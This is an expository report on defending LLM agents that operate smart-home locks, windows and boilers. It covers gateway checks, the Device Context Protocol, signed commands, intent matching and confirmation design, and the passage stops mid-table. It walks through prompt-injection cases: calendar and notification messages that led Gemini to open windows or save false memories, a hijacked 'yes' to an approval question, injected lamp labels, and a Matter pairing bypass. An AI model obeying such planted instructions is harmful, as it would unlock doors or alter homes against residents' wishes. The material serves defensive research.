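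Most household devices can't verify signatures that the owner adds to MQTT messages. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the broker could verify them instead, but the household would then have to trust the broker, which could still send the lock a false command.

Devices that use Matter, an industry standard for smart homes, check the sender's certificate and whether that sender may give the command. But Shafqat and Ranganathan (2024), in *Seamlessly Insecure*, bypassed these checks on five of the 15 Matter devices they tested, four bulbs and a plug, because the makers had left open a separate way to pair them. From about 30 feet outside the house, without the Wi-Fi password, the researchers took control through an app called AiDot while the owner's connection kept working. They recommend allowing only one control system at a time, which would prevent the attack but also stop owners who want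 two apps from using both.

### Preventing replay

A recorded command still has a valid signature, so the lock also needs a way to recognise old commands. The gateway can number its commands, and the lock can refuse any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. If the adult's unlock command at six o'clock was number 41, the lock will refuse a copy sent at seven.

Numbers alone don't stop an attacker who blocks command 42 and delivers it an hour later, because the lock hasn't received 42 before. The signed command also needs an expiry time, perhaps ten seconds after the gateway sends it. The lock then needs a reasonably accurate clock, and must safely recover the time and the last number after its battery runs out. Alternatively, the lock could send the gateway a random number, called a nonce, to include in the signed command. This doesn't need a clock, but it adds another exchange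 of messages before the door opens.

MQTT's built-in features don't replace these measures. Its "at least once" delivery setting can produce duplicate messages even without an attacker. A duplicate "unlock" usually does no harm, but a duplicate "toggle" reverses the first. MQTT 5.0 lets a sender set an expiry time, but an attacker can republish the contents as a new message with a new expiry time.

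### Topic permissions

The broker can limit which topics each program may use. The documentation for Mosquitto, a widely used broker, describes how an owner can list these permissions for each login in an *acl file*. In the example home, only the gateway should be able to publish to the lock's command topic. The lock needs to read that topic and publish its own status, and the agent needs neither permission. These rules would have stopped the direct message to a safety topic in Zhan and colleagues' test.

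Permissions can also make it harder to forge a sender. Mosquitto can limit each program to topics that contain its login name, so the hall sensor can publish only under its own name. A recipient can then identify the sender from the topic, as long as it trusts the broker and nobody has stolen the sensor's password.

Default settings can undo this. In *WTH*, a thread on Home Assistant's user forum, an owner complained that an ordinary household login had full access to the hub's bundled broker. The child's account, meant only for the television, could have published to the lock. The owner could fix this with a permissions file, but had to know one was needed.

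A command may also reach a device after its sender has lost permission to control it. An MQTT program can leave a "will" message for the broker to publish if its connection breaks, and the broker can also retain an ordinary message for devices that connect later. A guest could leave an unlock command in either form, and the broker might deliver it after the adults had revoked the guest's access. Yan Jia, the lead researcher on the 2021 device study, asked for a warning about this in OASIS's *Security Suggestions on MQTT Authorization* (2019), while agreeing that it wasn't a flaw in the protocol. According to a related message on the OASIS mailing list, Amazon's AWS IoT, IBM Watson IoT and Tuya Smart acknowledged the problem. The broker can prevent it by checking the sender's permission again at delivery. A lock that rejects expired commands would also refuse most of these messages.

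### Records that the agent can't alter

Home Assistant's *State and state object* explains that each change carries a "context" linking it to its cause, and that an automation's context points back to whatever triggered it. An owner can use this to tell whether a person or an automation turned on a light. But Home Assistant records the user only when it knows who that was, mainly for changes made through its own interface, so a forged message from the guest's laptop might leave no name.

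When an agent sends a command, the gateway should record more than the user's name, because a stranger's invitation may have prompted the command. It should also record the adult's original request, the proposed command, any outside content the agent had read, and the reason for allowing the command. The agent would have to supply some of this, so the log should distinguish what the gateway verified from what the agent reported.

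The agent must not be able to edit the log. HearthNet keeps its record on a separate computer, under an agent that can't operate devices, and saved all 153 events in its tests. Git links each version to the previous one, so changing an old entry also changes the identifiers of every later version. Somebody who controls that computer could still rewrite the whole history undetected, unless another machine holds a recent identifier to compare it with. The log would also miss any command that isn't reported to it, like the messages that skipped the monitoring topic in the earlier testbed. The lock should therefore keep its own count of bolt movements, which the adults can compare with the gateway's log, although a difference might only mean that somebody turned the bolt by hand.

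A detailed log creates the same privacy risks as the motion history and the camera feed. The household should limit who can read it and delete old entries after a few weeks, although an attack discovered later may then be impossible to trace.

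## What the gateway can check before a device moves

If the front-door lock accepts only commands that the gateway has signed, the door's security depends on how the gateway decides what to sign. Computer security has had a standard for such checks since 1972.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel assumed that one of the users was an attacker with a legitimate account who could write and run programs, so locking the computer room would not be enough. It proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

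The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must run on every attempt. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
- It must be small enough for somebody to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

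*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* defines these conditions strictly. Tampering includes changes made by hand, the operating system is not exempt from the check, and "small enough" means small enough to prove correct.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the time as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but lifted that limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor wouldn't have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check. Hiring people to attack the system wouldn't have helped either, since a successful attack would reveal one flaw and a failed one wouldn't show that the system was secure.

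### The three conditions in a home

Commands may bypass a home gateway if they come from the lock maker's app, a second control system or an agent connected through Google. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists less obvious ways around a check, including a helper interface, an alternative client program and a file that the agent generates. In the example home, that file could be a routine that the agent saves today and the hub runs next week. If the hub runs routines without a check by the gateway, the whole hub and every plug-in inside it become part of the trusted computing base.

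To prevent tampering, the gateway should at least run separately from the agent. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy called ARM that checks each tool call and runs in its own process, where the agent can't modify the rules or the permissions. Preventing people from tampering is harder in a house, where the gateway may sit in an unlocked cupboard and a former partner may still have an administrator account. Changing the rules should require an adult's login, and the agent should have no command for it.

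The gateway's program can be small, since a home has only a few dozen commands. But it probably runs on a general-purpose operating system far larger than Honeywell's, and a flaw there could let an attacker alter the gateway. Almost every home gateway is therefore too large to meet Anderson's standard. A household can reduce the risk by running little else on that computer, but it can't prove that the whole system is correct.

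The reference monitor also depends on separate measures to identify users, provide physical security and protect communications, which Anderson leaves out. If the child picks up an adult's unlocked phone and approves a command, even a perfect monitor will accept the approval.

An agent that controls devices through MCP doesn't automatically get a reference monitor. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that authorisation is optional in MCP and that the protocol gives the client and server no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. MCP also leaves much of the validation to whoever writes the software. A gateway therefore has to add rules such as allowing a child to control the television but not the door.

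### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply the reference monitor to language-model agents. They divide each action into three phases:

1. **Propose.** The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in its parameters.
2. **Decide.** An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares the proposal with the policy. It also uses the context, such as who is asking and what the session permits, and returns "allow" or "deny".
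3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the action into a real command. The model never writes that command itself.

The fixed list is a finite set of action types, *A*. Each action has parameters of defined types, and a function σ makes the decision:

σ(*a*, *params*, *ctx*) = allow or deny

Here *a* is the action, *params* its parameters and *ctx* the context. In the example home, *A* might contain "lock", "unlock", "move window", "set temperature" and "switch television". "Air the bedroom" isn't in the set, so it has no effect if a model invents it. Jamshidi and colleagues' catalogue of ten network defences works the same way.

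Bhattarai and Vu argue that a finite set of actions need not be too restrictive for a useful agent, because whoever deploys the agent can add any legitimate action that doesn't allow free-form execution. Their example is a research assistant that reads documents and sends email, where much of the danger lies in free text. The method suits a home better because a lock or a boiler has only a few functions. However, adding "run this script" to the set would remove the limit, as would adding "create a routine" unless the gateway checks each command in the routine when it runs.

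### What the theorem guarantees

According to the theorem, if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action that is outside *A* or for which σ returns "deny". A correct implementation must be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same answer), contain no language model and check every action before it runs.

If every action passes through the gate, and the gate releases only actions that are in *A* and that σ allows, a forbidden action can't reach a device. This holds however persuasive the injected text is, because σ doesn't take that text as input. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of assumptions a designer has to verify.

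The context *ctx* needs more scrutiny than it gets in the theorem. The model can't change the function σ, but it may be able to change σ's inputs. If *ctx* contains a confirmation that only the agent reported, or a faked smoke alarm, σ can work correctly and still return "allow" based on false information.

*KAIJU* (2026) reduces this problem by taking the inputs to its gate from several sources, none of them the model. A policy determines which tools the agent may use, and whoever starts the task determines how far it may go. A scheduled task might only be able to observe, while a person can authorise the agent to operate a device. The tool's author rates how serious each action is, and an external authority supplies a further clearance. The seriousness rating can depend on the action's arguments, so a gateway could treat locking and unlocking differently even if a single function does both.

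Even with a trustworthy context, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's actions are authorised, not that they are harmless. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who is authorised to send email and sends something harmful. Similarly, a gate that allows the agent to set the heating anywhere from 5 to 30 degrees will let it choose 30 on a hot night. A gate that allows everything also satisfies the theorem, since it never returns "deny".

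A policy that looks sensible can miss an attack even when the gate enforces it perfectly. One of their sample rules requires the user's confirmation before the agent reads confidential data if the latest input came from an untrusted source. A similar rule for opening windows wouldn't have stopped the delayed attack on Gemini, because the latest input was then the victim's own "thanks".

Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that designing a gate is difficult and that no program can decide for every possible action whether it is safe. They therefore prefer conservative rules, even though these sometimes block legitimate actions. Their proposed targets include no forbidden actions on injection benchmarks, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked and a median decision time below 50 milliseconds, but they report no tests of their own.

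### The Device Context Protocol

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a more concrete design. The protocol (DCP) is for devices with microcontrollers too small to run MCP. A program called the Bridge takes the gateway's place between the agent and the devices. It holds a manifest for each device, a file that lists the device's functions, their parameters and the permission each function needs.

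| Check | Condition for passing | A proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The manifest lists it | "Air the bedroom" |
| Permission | The session's capability token includes the permission and hasn't expired | "Unlock" with a token that only allows reading |
| Type | Each parameter is the right kind of value | "Warm" where the manifest requires a number |
| Range | Each number is within the declared limits | 72 where the limits are 5 and 30 |

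According to the Device Context Protocol specification, a capability token is a signed list of permissions with an expiry time and a session name, and the Bridge verifies it on every call. Each permission names a kind of command, such as "lamp.write", rather than an individual command.

The manifest also gives the unit of each number and whether the function supports a dry run, in which the device predicts the result of a command without carrying it out. These checks add almost no delay. On the same chip, Yang measured a median round trip of 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 with a plain text format that had no checks.

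### An unlock command

Among the example projects that DCP publishes is a door lock. By default, the agent's session can only read the lock's state. If the agent proposes "unlock the front door", the checks run as follows:

1. The Bridge finds "unlock" in the lock's manifest, along with the permission it needs, "lock.admin".
2. The session has only "lock.read", so the Bridge refuses the call and sends nothing to the lock.
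3. The agent may still request a dry run. The lock replies that it would change from locked to unlocked, and the bolt stays where it is.
4. An adult issues a separate token that includes "lock.admin" and expires after 300 seconds.
5. The agent repeats the command with that token. The Bridge verifies the signature, expiry time and permission, then sends the command, and the bolt opens.

The token is still valid after the door opens. If the adult comes in and locks the door a minute later, the agent can unlock it again at any time in the next four minutes or so. Yang acknowledges that the tokens are coarse and don't limit which functions the agent calls, which parameters it sets or how often it uses a token. If the same Bridge controls the back door and that door's manifest also uses the name "lock.admin", the token would presumably open that door too. A household could avoid this by giving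 each door its own permission name.

The Device Context Protocol specification makes the permission field optional, although Yang describes it as part of every function. If a manufacturer omitted the field from "unlock", the Bridge would have no permission requirement to check.

### A thermostat command

The thermostat's manifest might require the target temperature to be a number between 5 and 30, in Celsius. If an adult asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, the model may read the unit in the tool's description, convert the value and send 22, which the Bridge accepts. If the model sends 72 instead, the Bridge rejects the command as out of range.

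In the second case, the range check caught the unit error. The unit in the manifest is only text, and the Bridge receives a bare number from the model, so it can't tell which unit the number is in. A number in the wrong unit still gets through if it is within range, as could happen with the window that opens by 10% or 10 centimetres. Yang's claim that declared units eliminate these mistakes is therefore too strong. Declared units make them less likely by telling the model which unit to use.

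The manifest can also be wrong. The release notes for Device Context Protocol *v0.3.1* (2026) describe an example device that refused every request to play a tone because its manifest declared the wrong type for the duration. That mistake was easy to notice, but a range that was too wide could go unnoticed for years.

### Dry runs and physical consequences

A dry run is most useful when something other than the model checks the result. If an injected instruction has already led the model to plan to open the door, a prediction that the door will open won't stop it. The gateway could show the prediction to an adult or compare it with a rule. It would still depend on the device's software to predict correctly without moving the bolt, and the state of the house might change before the real command arrived.

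Range checks also miss the combined effect of several commands. Opening the window halfway and setting the heating to 25 degrees are both within their limits, but together they waste heat through the open window. *TwinGridShield* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that control power grids, where a well-formed command can disconnect part of the network from the rest. After checking the command's name, target and numbers, its monitor simulates the grid to predict its state after the command, and releases the command only if that state is acceptable.

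Its guarantee assumes that every command goes through the monitor, that the equipment executes only released commands and that the simulation predicts the relevant quantities exactly. Exact prediction is unrealistic in a house where people open doors and leave ovens on. The household would have no guarantee with an approximate simulation, but it could still catch serious mistakes, such as turning the boiler off for a week in January.

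### Devices that trust the Bridge

*DCP* (2026), the package page for the Device Context Protocol, lists "Devices trust the Bridge" among the protocol's design principles. A device doesn't check capability tokens and assumes that the Bridge has already approved any frame (a single message in DCP's format) it receives. Yang presents this as a deliberate trade-off, giving up a second layer of defence so that very cheap chips can use the protocol.

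Whether this is safe depends on the connection. If a cable runs directly from the Bridge's computer to the lock, nobody else can send a frame without touching the cable. If the frames travel over MQTT and the guest's laptop is allowed to publish to the lock's topic, the lock will act on the laptop's frames without any token, range or unit check, because those checks all run in the Bridge.

DCP offers optional signed frames for shared connections, but the Bridge and the device have to agree in advance to use them. Yang left out any marker showing whether a frame is signed because an attacker could use it to switch signing off. But the specification doesn't require devices to reject a sequence number they have already received, so a recorded "unlock" command might work a second time even with signing on.

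Some locks are stricter about who controls them. Silicon Labs' *Door Lock* documents a sample lock for Z-Wave, a home radio protocol, that works only after a controller with suitable security has added it to the network. Such a lock should ignore the guest's laptop, but an attacker who takes over its controller can still open it. A device can limit the damage by enforcing some rules itself, and DCP permits this. A thermostat that rejects any setting above 30 degrees would still do so if an attacker took over the Bridge. A lock has no equivalent limit, since "unlock" is a normal command.

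The Bridge therefore has to meet Anderson's conditions. It is small enough to do well on size, at about 1,800 lines of Python, though it relies on Python itself and the operating system. How well it resists tampering depends on how the household installs it. Developers can build the Bridge into a larger application, where it may share a process with the agent. If it runs separately, the command that launches it sets its starting permissions, and the key that signs tokens may be on the same computer. An agent that could edit files and run commands on that computer might grant itself "lock.admin". Device Context Protocol's *Security policy* recommends running the Bridge under its own account with minimal file access and keeping the key in a secure store.

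### 675 calls to a lamp

Yang tested the checks on commands from real models. The test device was a smart lamp with functions to set the brightness, set a text label and reboot. Five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each. The prompts covered numbers out of range, confused units, wrong types, unknown functions, actions beyond the session's permissions, and prompt injection. The injection prompts used seven attack templates from the AgentDojo benchmark.

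The models produced 675 usable tool calls. Yang ran each one through DCP's Bridge and through the validation rules of three alternatives: plain MCP, a version of MCP for small devices, and OpenAPI, a common way of describing web services. A call counted as refused if the validator stopped it before it reached the device.

The Bridge refused only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the confused-units category, mostly because the models had already corrected the numbers. For example, when asked to set the brightness to 200, they usually sent 100.

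All 138 calls in the permissions category were attempts to reboot the lamp. The Bridge and OpenAPI refused every one, while both versions of MCP let them all through. The Bridge's perfect score shows that its permission check worked, but it isn't a success rate in the usual sense, because the session had no permission to reboot and the Bridge applies the same rule each time. More calls, from better or worse models, would have given the same result.

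The Bridge also refused 125 of the 160 injection calls, or 78%. Most of them were not attempts to operate the lamp.

| What the model did with the injected text | Calls | Refused | Check that refused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the lamp's label | 153 | 118 | Limits on text |
| Tried to reboot the lamp | 7 | 7 | Permission |
| Total | 160 | 125 | |

In a first run, with 295 calls from two of the models, DCP could not yet restrict the text in a label. It let every label through and refused 30% of the injection calls, compared with 50% for OpenAPI. Yang then added a maximum length and a pattern of permitted characters and reran the same 295 calls, and DCP also refused 50% of the injection calls. The second result shows only that the fix worked on the calls that had exposed the problem.

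The larger set of 675 calls is a better test, but its result depends heavily on those limits. Without them, the Bridge would have refused only the seven reboots, or 4% of the injection calls. The 78% mainly measures how well a text filter recognised unsuitable labels for a lamp, so it is weak evidence of how often the Bridge would stop an injected command to a lock.

The 35 labels that got through may also be harmful. The release notes give an example rule that allows up to 64 letters, digits, spaces and simple punctuation marks, which is enough for a short instruction in plain English. If the hub later includes the lamp's label in its device list, the model will read that instruction again in another conversation. The same rule would reject "Zoë's lamp" because it allows neither the accent nor the apostrophe.

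Yang used only adversarial prompts, so a Bridge that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't show how many ordinary requests the Bridge would block. The test also didn't include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, although this matters more for how often models produce bad calls than for how the Bridge handles them.

### When the agent needs the permission

The reboots failed because the session didn't need to reboot anything and so had no permission to. Many household permissions can work this way. An agent that only reports whether the door is locked should never have permission to unlock it. Injected text then can't make the agent unlock the door through the Bridge, even if the attack goes undetected.

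But if one of the adults uses a wheelchair and wants the agent to open the front door on request, the session needs the unlock permission.

| Where the unlock command came from | Token includes "lock.admin" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The adult's request | No | Refused |
| A stranger's invitation | No | Refused |
| The adult's request | Yes | The door unlocks |
| A stranger's invitation | Yes | The door unlocks |

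The function exists and takes no number that could be out of range, so the result depends only on the token. The token is valid, so the Bridge treats both commands the same way. Device Context Protocol's security policy excludes misuse of a legitimately granted permission and leaves that problem to whoever sets up the system.

Shorter-lived tokens help somewhat. The developers recommend lifetimes of minutes where possible, and a 300-second token issued once a day is valid for only 0.35% of the day. But an attacker doesn't have to guess when a token will be valid, because injected text could tell the agent to wait until the adult next asks it to unlock the door. A token that worked only once, for one named door, would stop the agent from unlocking that door again or opening another. DCP doesn't offer such tokens, but a gateway could.

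Even a single-use token could authorise the wrong command if the gateway gave it to the agent before seeing the proposed command. To prevent this, the gateway would have to receive the adult's order directly, match it to the proposed command and issue permission for that command only. An adult who can't easily reach a phone or a button may have to speak the order, and the gateway would then need to establish who spoke and which door they meant.

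## Whether a permitted command is what the user wanted

Suppose an adult asks the assistant to unlock the front door one evening. The next evening, the same adult asks what is on tomorrow's calendar, and an invitation from a stranger there causes the model to plan to unlock the door. The gateway receives the same tool call both times, and both calls pass its permission and range checks. To tell them apart, the gateway has to compare each call with something the agent didn't write.

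### Matching a command to an order

The comparison requires a record of the adult's order that shows who gave it, when, and which device and action it covers. On the first evening, the gateway would find that an adult had ordered the front door to be unlocked a few seconds earlier. On the second evening, it would find only a question about the calendar, which doesn't authorise any device action.

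People also leave details out of their commands, so the gateway needs to track where each argument came from. If an adult says "unlock the door" and the model fills in "back door", it matters whether the model got that detail from the adult's settings or from a stranger's email.

A trustworthy origin isn't enough, however. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, but the user never asked for that address. Similarly, the home's own device list contains both doors, so a model that picks the wrong one has used a trusted source. Their system, IntentFlow, requires two conditions for any argument that determines whom or what a command affects:

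safe(*v*) = IntentAuthorises(*v*, *a*, *I*) and ProvenanceAllowed(*v*, role(*a*), *P*)

Here *v* is the value, *a* is the argument it fills, *I* is the record of what the user authorised, and *P* is the policy that sets which sources may supply each kind of argument.

In 50 test attacks where the wrong value came from trusted material, IntentFlow blocked every attack, while a check on origin alone blocked none. IntentFlow also allowed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. But the researchers supplied the correct record of each user's intent, so the result shows only how well the comparison works when the request has already been understood correctly. The prototype also accepts most values that appear anywhere in the request. A home gateway built the same way could accept "back door" as the door to unlock after an adult said, "Unlock the front door but leave the back door locked."

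Users sometimes deliberately leave a value to an outside source, as in "set the boiler to whatever the manual recommends". *ToolFence* (2026) accepts a value from a tool only if the user explicitly asked the agent to get it from that tool. The rule is sensible, but ToolFence applies it with a language model, which could misread the request.

### AuthGuard-R

AuthGuard-R, the robot defence based on signed missions, is meant to stop attackers from diverting a robot to tasks that are safe but unauthorised. A robot could carry medicine to the wrong nursing station without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, so a safety check would not detect the diversion.

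Before the robot starts, a program drafts the mission from the operator's request, and the operator checks and signs it. Besides the permitted actions, objects, places and times, the mission names the robot and sets numerical limits, any conditions that must hold and a one-time number that prevents reuse. If the request is ambiguous ("bring the package to the office"), the operator has to say which package and which office before signing. The model can then plan however it likes, but the robot carries out an action only if two separate gates accept it:

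Execute = authorised by the mission and safe in the current state

Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the attacker controls the planner completely, knows the rules and can adapt after each refusal. The attacker doesn't have the operator's signing key and can't alter the gates, the clock, the register of used missions or the software that tracks the robot's position. The defence still depends on a lot of components working correctly. For example, if the positioning software confuses two rooms, the authorisation gate will approve a delivery to the wrong one.

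Their first test used 11 hand-written actions that were physically safe but outside the mission. The safety gate alone allowed all 11, while the two gates together blocked all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate actions. If those seven were a random sample of legitimate work, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 35%, at the 95% confidence level, because the sample is so small.

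The 240 live trials covered six kinds of diversion, including a changed destination, a substituted object and an excessive setting. Each planning model faced every kind ten times with prepared wording and ten times with wording that a second model revised after seeing the planner's replies. The gate rejected 109 unauthorised actions, 23 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 from Qwen2.5 7B, so its performance didn't depend on which planner proposed the actions. The trials ran in software, without a robot or a simulator.

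The researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but during testing they left that condition out of the mission. The mission therefore permitted a return they didn't want, and the gate allowed it. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. An adult who writes "the agent may open the window" and forgets to add "when somebody is at home" has made the same mistake.

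### What a home has instead of a signed mission

People won't formally authorise every small action in their home, such as opening a window, so an agent has to rely on the rights of each account, any standing rules and what somebody has just said. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to turn a request into something a program can enforce. It distinguishes the user's words (expressed intent), the software's interpretation of them (inferred intent) and the part of that interpretation that the rules allow (authorised intent).

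If asked to "make the house ready for the night", the software might decide to lock the door, close the window and open the back door for the cat. House rules would block the last step, but they wouldn't stop a misinterpretation that led only to permitted commands. The gateway should therefore accept an unlock order only if the adult names the door and the action.

HearthNet, the home system that Zhan and colleagues built, uses something close to a small mission. Each command that changes a device needs a short-lived "actuation lease", which specifies the agent allowed to use it, the device, the operation, the permitted range of values and an expiry time. The software that controls the device rejects any command without a matching lease. This is a good format for a household permission, but in the example home the gateway, not a language model, would have to issue the leases from its own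 record of orders.

Commands can also conflict. In HearthNet's demonstration, a scheduled evening routine tried to dim the lights after a user working from home had asked for suitable lighting. The main agent kept the user's setting because it was an explicit request, and it resolved all five such conflicts in the tests. For the door, though, the adults should decide in advance whether a request to leave it unlocked tonight for someone's sister overrides the rule that locks it at eleven.

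### Watching for misuse with AegisMCP

A different approach is to let commands through and watch for suspicious combinations. AegisMCP does this for homes whose agents use MCP. Its target scenarios include a night-time unlock and an agent that disables a siren and then opens the door.

The system records when an agent calls a tool, when it adds a new tool server, and when data leaves for an outside address. It doesn't read the content of the traffic. Every ten seconds, it turns these events into a graph of agents, tools, devices and addresses. A small neural network scores each new connection. The system combines that score with others, such as how long the chain of calls is and whether the destination is new, and raises an alert if the total is high.

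Zhan and colleagues trust the collector that records events and its storage. They also assume that the MCP software reports events faithfully and that the devices' software is sound. The attacker can influence what the agent reads but can't interfere with the collector. Commands that bypass MCP are outside the system's scope.

The test used one to two days of synthetic household activity, with attacks in about 10% of sessions. The system's AUROC was 0.985, meaning that a randomly chosen attack session would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one 98.5% of the time. An alarm, however, needs a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to limit false positives to 2%, the system caught 55.7% of attack sessions and raised 0.072 false alarms an hour, or about 12 a week. A detector using only network traffic caught 12.7%.

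These figures cover data theft and malicious tool servers. The researchers acted out the night-time unlock on their test bench but give no detection rate for it. It is probably harder to detect, because a single unlock command produces a very short chain, and an adult who comes home late produces the same one.

The alert would also come too late to keep the door locked. The neural network processes each batch in less than a millisecond, but only after the ten-second batch has ended and two more seconds have passed for late messages to arrive. An alert would therefore arrive roughly 2 to 12 seconds after the command, whereas a bolt takes about half a second to move.

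Late detection is still useful. An adult who learns within 12 seconds that the door has opened can lock it again or call for help, and can switch off a camera soon after it starts streaming, before it shows much. Detection can also reveal misuse in which every command is permitted. But a detector that misses 44% of attacks shouldn't decide whether the door opens. If a dangerous combination of commands is known in advance, the gateway can prevent it with an ordinary rule, such as refusing to unlock the door for ten minutes after anyone disables the siren.

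### When the user's "yes" answers a different question

If the gateway has no clear order from the user, it can prompt the user to confirm the command. The confirmation crosses a separate trust boundary, because relying on it means assuming that the user understood the question and that the answer was a reply to that question.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on that assumption. After the calendar-invitation attacks, Google stopped planted text from triggering a device command when the user later said something like "thanks". Through trial and error, the researchers concluded that a safeguard now compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output. If that output was a question about whether to open the window and the user said yes, the command went ahead.

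They then sent the victim a phone message containing instructions for Gemini. When the victim asked Gemini to read out new notifications, its output included a harmless question that the victim understood and a question about opening the window, in a form the victim didn't hear or didn't understand. The victim said yes to the harmless question, and the safeguard treated this as consent to open the window. The researchers used the same method to get Gemini to save false information in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task, neither of which they had managed with the calendar attack.

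SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published the details the following June. The report doesn't give success rates, and SafeBreach inferred how the safeguard works from outside Google. The reported fix makes Gemini better at recognising malicious text, but it doesn't necessarily remove the weakness in the confirmation, which is that the agent both wrote the question and relayed the answer. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, the danger was greatest when people used Gemini hands-free, for example while driving.

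### What a sound confirmation needs

The SafeBreach attack would have failed if the gateway had shown its own confirmation prompt on a screen the agent couldn't write to. Under the general test in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already work this way, since the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the customer has seen.

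For the front door, each requirement blocks a particular attack:

- The question has to name the device and the action. An adult who approves "the door request" might be opening the back door.
- The gateway has to write the question from the command itself. An agent that writes it could describe an unlock command as a battery check.
- The answer has to reach the gateway through a channel the agent can't write to, or the agent could answer for the adult.
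- The gateway has to store the command it asked about and run that stored copy once, soon afterwards. Otherwise the agent could change the command after the adult approves it.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that does all this, using a passkey on the owner's phone to sign each approval. They replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks in which the agent falsely described what it was doing. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the approver saw the gateway's description. All the attacks in that 3% used actions that the policy allowed without requiring approval.

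The approver in that test was a program that compared the displayed action with the task, so 3% is close to the best possible result. The gateway's card didn't help a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote when it also displayed the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 5%, so a household card should leave the explanation out.

They also gave both kinds of description to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part in any of these experiments.

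Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with using a trustworthy display on the agent's own computer, which is unsurprising because the tests never let the attacker take over that display. The phone is the safer choice in a home where the agent and gateway share a computer in a cupboard.

### The costs of asking

People get used to approving actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

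The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. From these numbers, the group with rules let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% for the group that approved every action individually. People might pay more attention to their own front door than to a simulated inbox, but it would be risky for a household to rely on that.

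Approval prompts can also push people to give up control altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. Many agents offer an "always allow" button, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that each click permanently expands the agent's permissions. The card for a lock shouldn't have such a button. It could show whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests.

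An attacker can exploit this fatigue by sending repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway shows one card at a time, merges identical requests and locks out a requester after three refusals. With these limits, repeated requests still succeeded against their simulated human approver in 45% to 60% of trials, compared with 100% without them.

In an emergency such as a fall, a person may be unable to answer. This problem also came up in the PromptShield Home tests. Chepuri and Srivastava let operators approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping the robot or calling for help. A home's list could include turning on the lights, sounding an alarm and phoning a relative. It shouldn't include unlocking the door based only on the agent's judgment, because an attacker would then only need to persuade the agent that there was an emergency.

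An adult who can't easily hold a phone may want to open the door by speaking, but voice-only use is harder to secure because the agent can imitate any question the gateway asks through the same loudspeaker. One solution is a large button that only unlocks the front door, so the adult knows what they are approving without needing a screen. The button would be mounted on a wheelchair or beside the bed and connected only to the gateway. Somebody who can't press a button would need another kind of switch, or would have to accept the risks of using voice.

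Unequal rights also affect whom the gateway should ask. If every card goes to one adult's phone, that adult learns whenever the other comes home and can refuse to let them in. AuthGuard-R can require two approvals for risky actions, which makes sense for hazardous materials in a factory but in a home would let either adult lock the other out. Each adult should be able to unlock the door alone, and the card should go to whoever made the request, if the gateway can identify them.

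### A policy for the lock, window and boiler

The policy below requires confirmation only where a wrong command could do serious harm. An adult who taps "unlock" in the gateway's own app has already specified the exact command, so the gateway doesn't request confirmation. It sends a confirmation card only when the command comes through the agent.

| Command | Who may order it | What the gateway requires |
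|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | Anyone in the house, or the 11 p.m. rule | Nothing more |
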